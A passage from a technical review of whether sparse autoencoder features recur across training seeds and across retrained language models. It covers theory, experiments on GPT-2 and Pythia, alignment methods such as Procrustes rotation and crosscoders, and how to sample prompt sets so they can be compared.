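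Under strong assumptions, enough data would in theory make the disagreement disappear. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations approaches the one trained on all of them as the number of activations grows. They assume that any given SAE's average losses on the fraction and on the full set approach the same value, that training gets close to the lowest achievable loss, and that only one dictionary achieves that loss, apart from the order of its latents. Both SAEs must then end up near that dictionary.

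The GPT-2 experiments cast doubt on these last two assumptions. Gerasimov trained all the SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so differences between samples can't explain why the SAEs differ. If about 8 per cent of latents still fail to recur after 10 billion tokens, either training keeps getting stuck in different local optima or several dictionaries are almost equally good.

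## Why do some features fail to come back, and does it matter?

A latent may fail to recur because training got stuck at a poor solution, in which case a better method should make reruns learn the same latents. It may also fail to recur because several dictionaries fit the activations about equally well. Different runs would then learn different dictionaries even if training were perfect.

### Training that gets stuck

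Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in an SAE's loss. A local optimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, and the random starting weights determine which one a run reaches. Paulo and Belrose would still have expected the optima to share more latents.

Reordering a dictionary's latents gives another local optimum with the same features, so having many local optima does not by itself imply that runs will learn different features. This leaves open why runs reach optima whose features differ.

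Synthetic data can show whether training misses features that could have been found. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 768 dimensions by adding up about 60 known directions at a time. When there were 3,072 directions in total, the latents of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions. With 9,216 directions, the average was 0.23, not far above the chance level of about 0.15. The team's own method, ConSDL, recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, so the SAE had missed directions that could be recovered from the data.

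ConSDL has no encoder. An ordinary SAE computes the strengths of all its latents in one step, whereas ConSDL searches for the best code for each activation, given the current dictionary:

$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - W_{\mathrm{dec}} z - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the penalty shrinks the strengths, ConSDL refits them without it, keeping the same latents active, before updating the dictionary. An extra loss term discourages nearly parallel latents from firing together. Choi and colleagues suspect that the codes from an ordinary encoder are poor enough to make the dictionary's training updates go wrong. When they kept the dictionary of the SAE with 3,072 latents and recomputed its codes, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95. For the SAE with 9,216 latents, the correlation stayed at 0.05 because the dictionary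 was wrong.

The larger SAE explained only 40 per cent of the variance, so it was clearly failing. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 explain nearly 90 per cent and still learn different features from one another. If they are stuck in local optima, those optima must be nearly as good as the best one.

### What a unique answer requires

Sparse-coding theory studies when a signal has only one sparse description, which is not always the case. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular unit vectors, u and v, and two mixtures of them, u + ½v and ½u + v, each scaled to length one. The activation 3u + 3v can be built from 3 units of u and 3 of v, or from 2.24 units of each mixture. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so two SAEs could have identical dictionaries and still activate different latents on the same token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026)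 uses a dictionary of this kind to prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

The spark condition rules such cases out. It requires that two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same activation. If two did, their difference would be a combination of up to 2k latents that cancels to zero, so the condition is equivalent to any 2k directions in the dictionary being linearly independent. This is impossible when 2k is larger than the number of dimensions. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so its limit is k = 256. Lim and colleagues saw agreement collapse at this value, although most of their latents were also dead.

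Song and colleagues adapt a classical theorem to SAEs. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, using k latents each time, then they must be the same apart from order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards meeting these requirements, because the sparsity is exact by design and minimizing the loss reduces the reconstruction error. The spark condition would hold if the encoder could always recover a code from its reconstruction, since two different codes could then never have the same reconstruction.

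Real SAEs fall short of this in several ways. Their reconstruction error is well above zero. The loss compares activations and not codes, so it doesn't directly check that the encoder returns the right code. The theorem also relies on a huge set of examples, of size

$$n = k \binom{F}{k}^2$$

For the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, with F = 16,384 and k = 20, the formula gives about 10¹³³ examples, and they had 5 × 10⁸ tokens. That many examples is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. For their small synthetic test with 16 directions and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800 examples, yet 50,000 were enough for the SAE to recover the directions closely.

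### Relaxing the conditions

Nelson and colleagues prove a more practical version. The spark condition covers every possible combination of latents, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. They consider only the combinations that fire on real activations. For any two activations, the latents that fire on either one must be close to perpendicular as a group, so that no combination of them nearly cancels. In addition, no two latents may always fire together, firing strengths must vary enough, and the SAE must reconstruct almost every activation well. Two SAEs that meet these conditions must have similar dictionaries and similar codes, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. (While checking the proof by computer after the paper's acceptance, they found that their original condition on firing strengths was too weak, and replaced it.)

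They also identify three properties of standard SAEs that work against uniqueness. First, firing strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary often needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite. Such a pair breaks the spark condition, because firing at strengths 2 and 1 adds the same vector as firing at 1 and 0. Second, the loss does nothing to keep apart latents that fire together. Third, a one-step encoder may be too simple to find the best code.

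Nelson and colleagues changed these one at a time in SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40, trained on Pythia-160M. In the table, code overlap is the number of matched latents that fire in both SAEs on the same token, divided by the number that fire in either.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean decoder cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
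| Also keeps co-firing latents apart | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also uses a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same in both SAEs, even though the average decoder cosine is above 0.8. Allowing negative strengths raises the number to about 31. The other two changes move the dictionary or the encoder closer to what the theory requires, but agreement falls. The last SAE has the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement, and Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimization.

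On synthetic data, all the changes together raised the decoder cosine from 0.61 to 0.999. But the comparison disadvantaged TopK, because about half of the true strengths were negative, which a TopK latent can't represent.

### Too many latents, or too few examples

Uniqueness also depends on having the right number of latents. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted directions, the best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but two such SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other. The spare latents had no planted direction left to match, so they differed between runs, which lowered the score between SAEs but not the score against the true directions. With 80 latents for 800 directions, each SAE could represent only some of the directions, so both scores were low (0.75 against the true directions and 0.60 between SAEs).

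One dictionary can have both problems, because some properties of text are much more common than others. In another synthetic experiment, the number of latents an SAE used for a group of directions grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. A group that appeared twice as often therefore got about 2.6 times as many latents, and rare groups got too few to represent all their directions.

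Firing frequency also matters on real activations. In Song's TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. But these two groups contain only 160 of the 16,384 latents. The other groups' averages range from 0.74 to 0.89, with a lot of variation inside each group, so frequency explains only part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose likewise found a significant number of unmatched latents that fired more often than the average latent found in all nine SAEs.

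### One region, divided differently

Several latents may also share a region of activation space that each run divides differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on their 96 GPT-2 SAEs, again counting a latent as stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of reruns and unstable if it had a match in at most 5 per cent.

They first measured each group's effective rank, which counts the dimensions the group occupies but gives less weight to those it barely uses. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 81 per cent of the 768 dimensions for stable latents and 65 per cent for unstable ones. It fell to 59 per cent when only latents recurring in at most 1 per cent of reruns counted as unstable. The unstable latents are somewhat more concentrated, but they still occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions.

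They trained a classifier to predict whether a latent was unstable from its decoder direction. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of latents it labels unstable that really are, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Labeling every latent unstable would score at most about 0.2. The classifier did almost as well on SAEs trained from other seeds, so unstable latents tend to lie in the same part of the space in every run.

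The most direct test takes the r main directions of the unstable latents in SAE a and asks how well they describe the unstable latents in SAE s. Let the columns of X_s be the unstable decoder directions of s, and let P_a(r) be the projection onto the r main directions from a. The score is the share of squared length that survives the projection:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

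Directions from another seed did nearly as well as the SAE's own. This supports the idea of a shared region, but some of the overlap may arise because activations vary more along some directions than others. Repeating the test with SAEs trained on surrogate data that has the same covariance but no features would show how much of the overlap this explains.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared region is enough to cause instability by building one into synthetic data. They generated 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane (a rank-2 subspace). Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds. The latents for the 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter. Spark theory predicts problems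 for these 20 because, with k = 8, it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, and any three directions in a plane are dependent.

Differences in direction within the plane can't fully explain why latents fail to recur. At the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, two random directions in a plane match about a quarter of the time. If the second SAE had ten latents at random angles in the plane, a latent in the plane from the first SAE would match at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The much lower observed rate suggests that many of the unstable latents point partly out of the plane and mix in other features. In GPT-2, however, the shared region has hundreds of dimensions, so two runs could easily learn directions within it that don't match.

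The activations still contained information about the 20 planted features. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted the contributions of the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true features, and using the cluster centres as decoder directions brought the dictionary much closer to those features. This isn't a practical method, because it required knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that in this case there were real features to find even though the latents failed to recur.

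A region might also have no single correct division. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), in which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue that a concept with several dimensions can have multiple valid sets of SAE directions. If so, different seeds should produce different sets, and no improvement in training would single one out. Gerasimov's tests can't distinguish this from the toy case, where the features were definite but the SAE missed them. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that a shared region explains every unstable latent.

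### What is lost with an unstable latent?

On average, unstable latents contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off N randomly chosen stable latents or 4N unstable ones, and repeated this ten times for each N. They removed more of the unstable latents because these fire less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. At those averages, the 4N unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as the N stable ones. Yet removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The pattern was the same when the team fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

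They again built SAEs from the pooled latents of many runs, but started from the latents that recurred least. After brief tuning, these SAEs explained less variance than an SAE trained from random weights on the same number of tokens.

These are averages over ordinary web text. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens can hardly affect such an average, even if it matters a lot when it fires. Unstable latents are almost dispensable for compressing activations, but the masking experiment is only weak evidence that they can be ignored when looking for a rare behaviour.

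The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling and punctuation. Typical explanations are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable latent and "reflexive pronouns and words referring to oneself or others" for a stable one. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone in 88 of 100 test cases.

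### Unmatched latents that make sense

Some latents that appear in only one SAE still have clear explanations. Paulo and Belrose generated an explanation for every latent in two of their Pythia SAEs, then had a language model use each explanation to guess which of 200 passages made the latent fire. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Latents found in more SAEs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also scored well. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language such as disclaimers and licensing terms. Its explanation scored 0.91, although its closest counterpart in the other SAE was a latent for punctuation and short connecting words, with a cosine similarity of only 0.27.

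Gerasimov's data support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than the scores from Paulo and Belrose. Of roughly 1,600 unstable latents, 1,020 had explanations that scored above 0.7, but that threshold is low. By the paper's description, 12 of the 14 test passages for each latent came from places where it fired, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.86.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they describe different groups of latents. Gerasimov's unstable latents are about 10 per cent of a GPT-2 dictionary, whereas about 35 per cent of Paulo and Belrose's latents had no match in eight reruns under a stricter criterion. The larger group probably includes many latents that would count as intermediate on GPT-2. A good explanation also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, since SAEs trained on random transformers can earn high explanation scores. The unmatched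 latents do show that a single SAE can miss patterns that people would find meaningful. Researchers who want to discover as many concepts as possible therefore have a reason to train several SAEs and keep the latents that don't match.

### Do the proposed cures work?

If one of these explanations is right, removing the cause should make reruns agree. Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two language models and two vision models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Across these 36 settings, matched latents had an average decoder cosine of 0.84 and an average correlation in firing strength of 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 per cent higher than the averages for six kinds of SAE, but only 2 and 13 per cent higher than those of the best SAE on each measure.

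Better codes therefore make firing more repeatable but have less effect on the dictionary. This fits the view that part of the disagreement comes from training. Nelson's five-step encoder is harder to reconcile with this result, because it also searched harder for good codes but reduced agreement. One difference is that Nelson's encoder learns its own weights, which can differ between runs, whereas ConSDL solves a fixed problem for each activation. ConSDL also uses an L1 penalty, and ReLU SAEs with that penalty were already more repeatable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Nobody has separated these effects. All four models have only 768 dimensions, so it is also unknown whether the gains would hold in larger models.

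Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that recurred under Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also left about 90 per cent of all latents dead. At k = 40, only 1,699 stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by shrinking the set of live latents, which would fit Song's finding about spare latents. They did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents, which would have tested this. The baseline of under 2 per cent is also unusually low. On the same language model, Lim and colleagues matched 66 to 84 per cent of latents at smaller values of k, though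 with half as many latents and a different criterion.

The surviving latents seemed more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3 per cent without the penalty to 13.0 per cent with it. However, these rates cover only latents with a valid explanation, which the researchers obtained for all 300 sampled latents without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8 per cent.

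Pooling latents gives the clearest evidence about local optima. The SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built from the most repeatable latents shows that a good, mostly repeatable dictionary exists for GPT-2. Every latent in it started with a reappearance rate of at least about 30 per cent, but some drifted during the tuning that followed and ended well below that. If the only problem were that runs get stuck before reaching a repeatable dictionary, a run that started at one should have stayed there. Some directions that differ between runs therefore seem to give a slightly lower loss.

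### Agreement that a method forces

A method can make runs agree without finding features that are any more real. For example, a method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would be perfectly consistent. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Jedryszek and Crook describe as a related approach, is a milder case. It trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features, so their agreement afterwards can't count as independent evidence that the features are real.

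Much of the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs came from the shared cluster centres that Brzozowski and Chung pointed out. The archetypal constraint can also harm reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they couldn't get them to reconstruct text activations competitively.

Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL with parts removed, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents. On the vision model CLIP, the version with only the search for codes had a mean decoder cosine of 0.84 between runs, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 9,270 of its latents were near-copies of others, so the runs matched on a much smaller set of directions. On Pythia-160M, adding the refitting step gave a cosine of 0.84 with 3,191 duplicates, while the full method gave 0.81 with none. The term that keeps latents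 apart therefore lowered the consistency score but improved the dictionary.

The best way to check whether consistency indicates correct features is to use synthetic data, where the true directions are known. Across the synthetic settings and methods that Choi and colleagues tested, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and the correlation for firing strengths was 0.99. Consistency is therefore a reasonable guide when comparing methods that don't force it, at least on data that are sparse sums of fixed directions. On real activations, independent tests of usefulness have so far shown little benefit from greater consistency. When Choi and colleagues classified text using the five most informative latents from Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.78 and TopK 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

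## Do features recur when the language model itself is retrained?

A latent may recur each time the SAE is retrained and still capture something found in only one copy of the language model. Researchers can test for this by retraining the language model from different starting weights and fitting a new SAE to it. The result is harder to interpret than when only the SAE is retrained, because the two language models have different internal coordinates and the SAE has also changed.

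### Why decoder cosines stop working

We can rotate a language model's residual stream by a matrix Q without changing the model's output if we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q and replace every matrix W that reads from it with WQᵀ. This ignores the normalisation steps, which restrict the choice of Q a little. The stream then carries Qh instead of h, and a module that computed Wh now computes (WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh. We therefore have no reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same orientation.

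Suppose a model with two dimensions represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1). A second model has the same features rotated by 90 degrees, so "plural" is (0, 1) and "past tense" is (−1, 0). The two directions for "plural" have a cosine of 0, while "past tense" in the first model and "plural" in the second have a cosine of 1. With hundreds of dimensions, such false matches are very unlikely, but the two models' directions for the same feature still don't match.

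The hidden neurons of an MLP can't rotate freely, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. But their order can differ between training runs, which also makes decoder cosines meaningless.

### Correlating firing on the same text

The simplest solution is to run both models on the same text and correlate their latents' activations. This doesn't involve coordinates, but the models need to split text into the same tokens.

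In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early study of SAEs on language models, Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers with the same design and data but different seeds, and an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. They matched each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' own neurons.

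Bricken and colleagues also checked whether latents that fire together have the same effect on the output. Two latents for Arabic script had a firing correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens was only 0.23. Most of the disagreement concerned small effects on unlikely tokens. When they instead compared latents by firing strength multiplied by effect on the token that actually came next, the results agreed closely with firing similarity, which means that latents that fired together were mostly helping to predict the same tokens.

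One reason latents agree better than neurons is that two models can pack the same features into their neurons differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of toy models that had to fit 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Almost no neuron had a correlation of 0.5 or more with any neuron in the other model, even among the features that both had learned. When Longon and colleagues compared SAE latents instead, using soft matching (a form of optimal transport), agreement rose significantly for the models with 16 and 32 neurons.

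*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery when linear regression is used to predict one set of activations from the other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares real models by which inputs lie close together in each. The overlap was usually higher for SAE codes than for raw activations, though not for every pair of models.

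Some of the agreement may come from the text alone, since SAEs on untrained transformers also learn latents that respond to single words. Comparing SAEs from two untrained models would show how much of the agreement comes from the text.

Firing comparisons also work across architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features in transformers and Mamba models and found most of them similar. Mamba models carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The paper also found that Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position later, so a comparison restricted to the same position could miss some matches.

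### Rotating one model onto the other

Another approach is to estimate the rotation and undo it. Run both models on the same T tokens, subtract each model's mean activation, and stack the results as the rows of two T × d matrices, X for the first model and Y for the second. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings Y closest to X:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert YR - X \rVert_F, \qquad R = UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$$

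The second model's decoder direction d′ⱼ becomes Rᵀd′ⱼ in the first model's coordinates, so its cosine with dᵢ is meaningful again. The rotation R has many parameters, so it should be fitted on some tokens and tested on others. Using a rotation also requires both models to have the same number of dimensions.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied this method to nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, running an SAE trained on one copy on the activations of the others. Without alignment, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value means that the SAE did worse than always predicting the mean activation. After the rotation, explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

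McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation, but his reconstruction figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In a smaller transformer trained on bracket sequences, he also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the noise's variance, almost as much as the 98 to 99 per cent it explained for another model's rotated activations. A rotation could therefore restore reconstruction just by lining up the directions in which activations vary most, even if the individual features don't correspond.

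Comparing how strongly each latent fires is a stricter test. When McCann ran the same SAE on two copies of Pythia and correlated each latent's firing strengths, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 per cent of latents had correlations above 0.5. The rotation raised the correlations, but many latents still fired differently in the two models.

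McCann also trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia and reports an average decoder cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers before any alignment. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations between the copies, which should leave learned directions near the chance level of about 0.18 for 4,096 latents. McCann interprets the high cosine as evidence that the decoders agree while the encoders don't. A more likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same dictionary. He doesn't state their seeds, and he drew their training activations from only about 65,000 tokens. If the SAEs did start from the same dictionary, each latent could turn by 16 degrees and the cosine would still be about 0.92. If they also barely moved from their starting weights, the firing correlations would be less informative about well-trained latents.

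Coordinates change even within one training run. An SAE trained on an early checkpoint of Pythia-70m had an explained variance of −0.86 on the final model, and 0.73 after a rotation.

### Comparing the geometry of whole dictionaries

One can also compare relations that a rotation leaves unchanged, instead of rotating the directions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) does this for models of different sizes and generations, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These models differ in more than their random seed, so the experiment tests a broader kind of recurrence.

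They first paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose firing correlated best with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose latents shared no word among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This usually left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. They used two measures to compare the decoder directions of the remaining latents.

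Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. The score rises if, in both models, the "Monday" latent is close to the "Tuesday" latent and far from the "angry" latent. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of each dictionary and looks for linear combinations that correlate across the paired latents. SVCCA is more permissive because it can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

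As a null, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. They also scored groups of latents with related meanings:

| Group | Pythia-70m and 160m: latents | SVCCA | Shuffled | Gemma-1-2B and 2-2B: latents | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
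| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Only the score for countries in Gemma could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Smaller groups score higher by chance, as measured by shuffling, so the raw scores of groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

This is good evidence that the matched latents have a similar arrangement in both models. We can infer little from it about how many features recur, because Lan and colleagues selected the pairs for similar firing and then removed most of them. The RSA scores are also much lower than the SVCCA scores, so the individual distances between latents match only loosely.

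To check whether text alone could produce the similarity, they compared SAEs on a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a copy whose weights were random except for the embeddings. Similarity was very low, and only about 1 per cent of pairs survived the filters. But with their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs survived even between trained models, so the number of surviving pairs isn't a sensitive test.

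### Separating the model from the SAE

If two latents in different models don't match, the models may have different features, or the two SAEs may have divided the same features differently. Bricken and colleagues mention both explanations for their low correlations. The solution is to train several SAEs on each model and make three comparisons with the same measure. The percentages here are made up:

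| Comparison | What differs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on model 1 | SAE seed | 60% |
| Two SAEs on model 2 | SAE seed | 56% |
| One SAE on each model | SAE seed and language model | 45% |

SAEs trained on the same language model agree on only 58 per cent of latents on average (top two rows), compared with 45 per cent for SAEs trained on different models. Retraining the language model therefore accounts for a drop of about 13 points, not for the full 55 per cent of latents that fail to match between models. Both comparisons need the same measure, and it has to work between models, as firing correlation does. Using decoder cosines within models and firing correlation between them would mix up the change of model with the change of measure.

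Agreement between SAEs trained on the same model can vary widely from one model to another. Lan and colleagues found an average SVCCA of 0.376 between matching layers for two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70m. Two SAEs on a one-layer TinyStories model reached 0.94. A baseline from one model and training recipe therefore can't be used for another.

A comparison between models can show little when the baseline, the match rate between two SAEs on the same model, is very low. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines language models before and after some of their weights are removed. Two SAEs on the same model shared only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of their latents, counting pairs that were each other's nearest neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.7. A match rate of 3 per cent between two models would therefore be about as high as anyone could expect.

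The same design works for individual latents. Suppose a latent has a match in all eight other SAEs trained on model 1 but in none of eight SAEs trained on model 2. Its reappearance rate is then probably at least 0.69 on model 1 and at most 0.31 on model 2, so an unlucky SAE seed is unlikely to explain the difference. Model 2 might still represent the same property, but its SAEs might split it among several latents. A claim about retraining in general also needs more than two language models, because extra SAEs only improve the estimates for the models they are trained on.

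### One SAE for both models

Training a single SAE on both models avoids matching altogether. The usual design is the crosscoder. In the form given in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025), it adds up the evidence from models A and B to get a single code, then rebuilds each model's activation from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W^A_{\mathrm{enc}} h^A + W^B_{\mathrm{enc}} h^B + b\bigr), \qquad \hat h^A = W^A_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b^A, \quad \hat h^B = W^B_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b^B$$

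Each latent has one firing strength, which both decoders use. Its firing correlation between the models is therefore 1 by definition, even if the models have nothing in common. The only evidence about sharing is in the decoders, which can differ in length. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows features across checkpoints of a model, uses the relative decoder norm. In its simplest form, this is

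$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d^B_i \rVert}{\lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert}$$

A latent with r near 0 or 1 contributes to only one model, and a latent with r near 0.5 contributes equally to both.

These labels can be wrong too. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, warns that training may suppress a shared direction in one condition or split it among several latents, making it look condition-specific. To guard against this, the study trains a null crosscoder on conditions that don't systematically differ, and requires the real crosscoder to find at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the null. Testing claims of *shared* latents would require the opposite null, such as a crosscoder trained on activations from mismatched texts.

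Other joint methods build in agreement more directly. In *SharedSAE* (2026), each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the models' codes are added together and one TopK operation selects the active latents for all of them. On half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's code. *SPARC* (2025) also uses a common TopK operation and trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) likewise trains one SAE on several vision models to reconstruct the others' activations from any one model's. The loss in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) directly rewards codes that agree across models.

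Forcing several models to share a code is reasonable if the aim is a common vocabulary. As a test of recurrence, it is circular unless the models' latents can differ when recurrence is measured. One option is to encode new text with each model separately and compare the active latents. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses small adapters to translate each model's activations into a common space, then encodes them with one SAE that receives no label for the source model. For two models given the same text, the number of latents active in both was about 0.6 of the number active in either, which means they shared roughly 24 of the 32 latents that each activates. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, an open model not used to train the SAE. This is stronger evidence of recurrence than a forced common code, though the adapters may account for much of the overlap.

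A joint SAE can also hide real differences. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) examines this for image and text representations, using synthetic data with known directions. When corresponding directions were close but distinct, a shared SAE tended to merge them into one. Training separate SAEs and then matching their latents recovered the true directions more accurately, because matching only reordered the latents without changing their directions.

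## How should two prompt sets be sampled so that they can be compared?

If an SAE trained on court rulings has different latents from one trained on recipes, the reason may be the subject matter, but it may also be that the recipes are shorter or fewer, or that the two SAEs started from different seeds. Matched sampling means drawing activations so that two conditions differ only in the factor under test. Reruns should therefore use identical text, and prompt sets should differ in only one respect.

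### Reruns on identical data

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish two sources of randomness in SAE training, the starting weights and the order of the batches. A rerun isolates the effect of the starting weights only if both SAEs receive the same activations in the same order. Suvorikova and colleagues met this condition by training all their TinyStories SAEs on the same stories and minibatches. The original study of archetypal SAEs varied the batches and kept the starting dictionary fixed, so its stability scores can't be compared with those from ordinary reruns.

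Often a single seed controls both the initial weights and the choice of text samples. Braun and colleagues, for example, used one seed for the weights and for the training and evaluation samples. High agreement between seeds is encouraging under this design because it holds despite both changes, but low agreement would be ambiguous because either change could have caused it.

It is better to use separate seeds for training the SAE and for drawing samples. Li gave each SAE a training seed and used other seeds for the random draws in his measurements, so he could repeat a measurement on a new sample without changing the SAE. Hardware can also introduce small differences, but these seem negligible. When Suvorikova and colleagues repeated their computation on a second GPU, their transport costs, which were around 1, changed by at most 0.0003.

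### What to match between prompt sets

Two collections of text usually differ in many ways at once. These are the main ones to control:

| Property | Problem if it differs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | One SAE has had more training | Give every SAE the same number of tokens |
| Document length | Long documents supply most of the tokens | Cut all documents to one length |
| Token position | Early tokens have little context | Use the same positions in every document |
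| Format or chat template | Latents for markup look like latents for the topic | Use the same template for both sets, or none |
| Language | Vocabulary and tokenization change with the content | Keep to one language, unless language is the factor |
| Topic | Latents for one subject look like latents for a style or task | Draw the same mix of topics |

Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more tokens of the same kind of data can greatly increase the share of latents that match.

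A latent could seem weaker on a set of short questions only because more of their tokens have little text before them. The first five tokens make up a quarter of a 20-token question but only 0.5 per cent of a 1,000-token article. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote new texts meant to activate a given latent. In about 30 per cent of these texts, at most five tokens came before the token meant to activate it. Most of these short-context texts still activated the latent, but they failed more often than texts with more preceding tokens.

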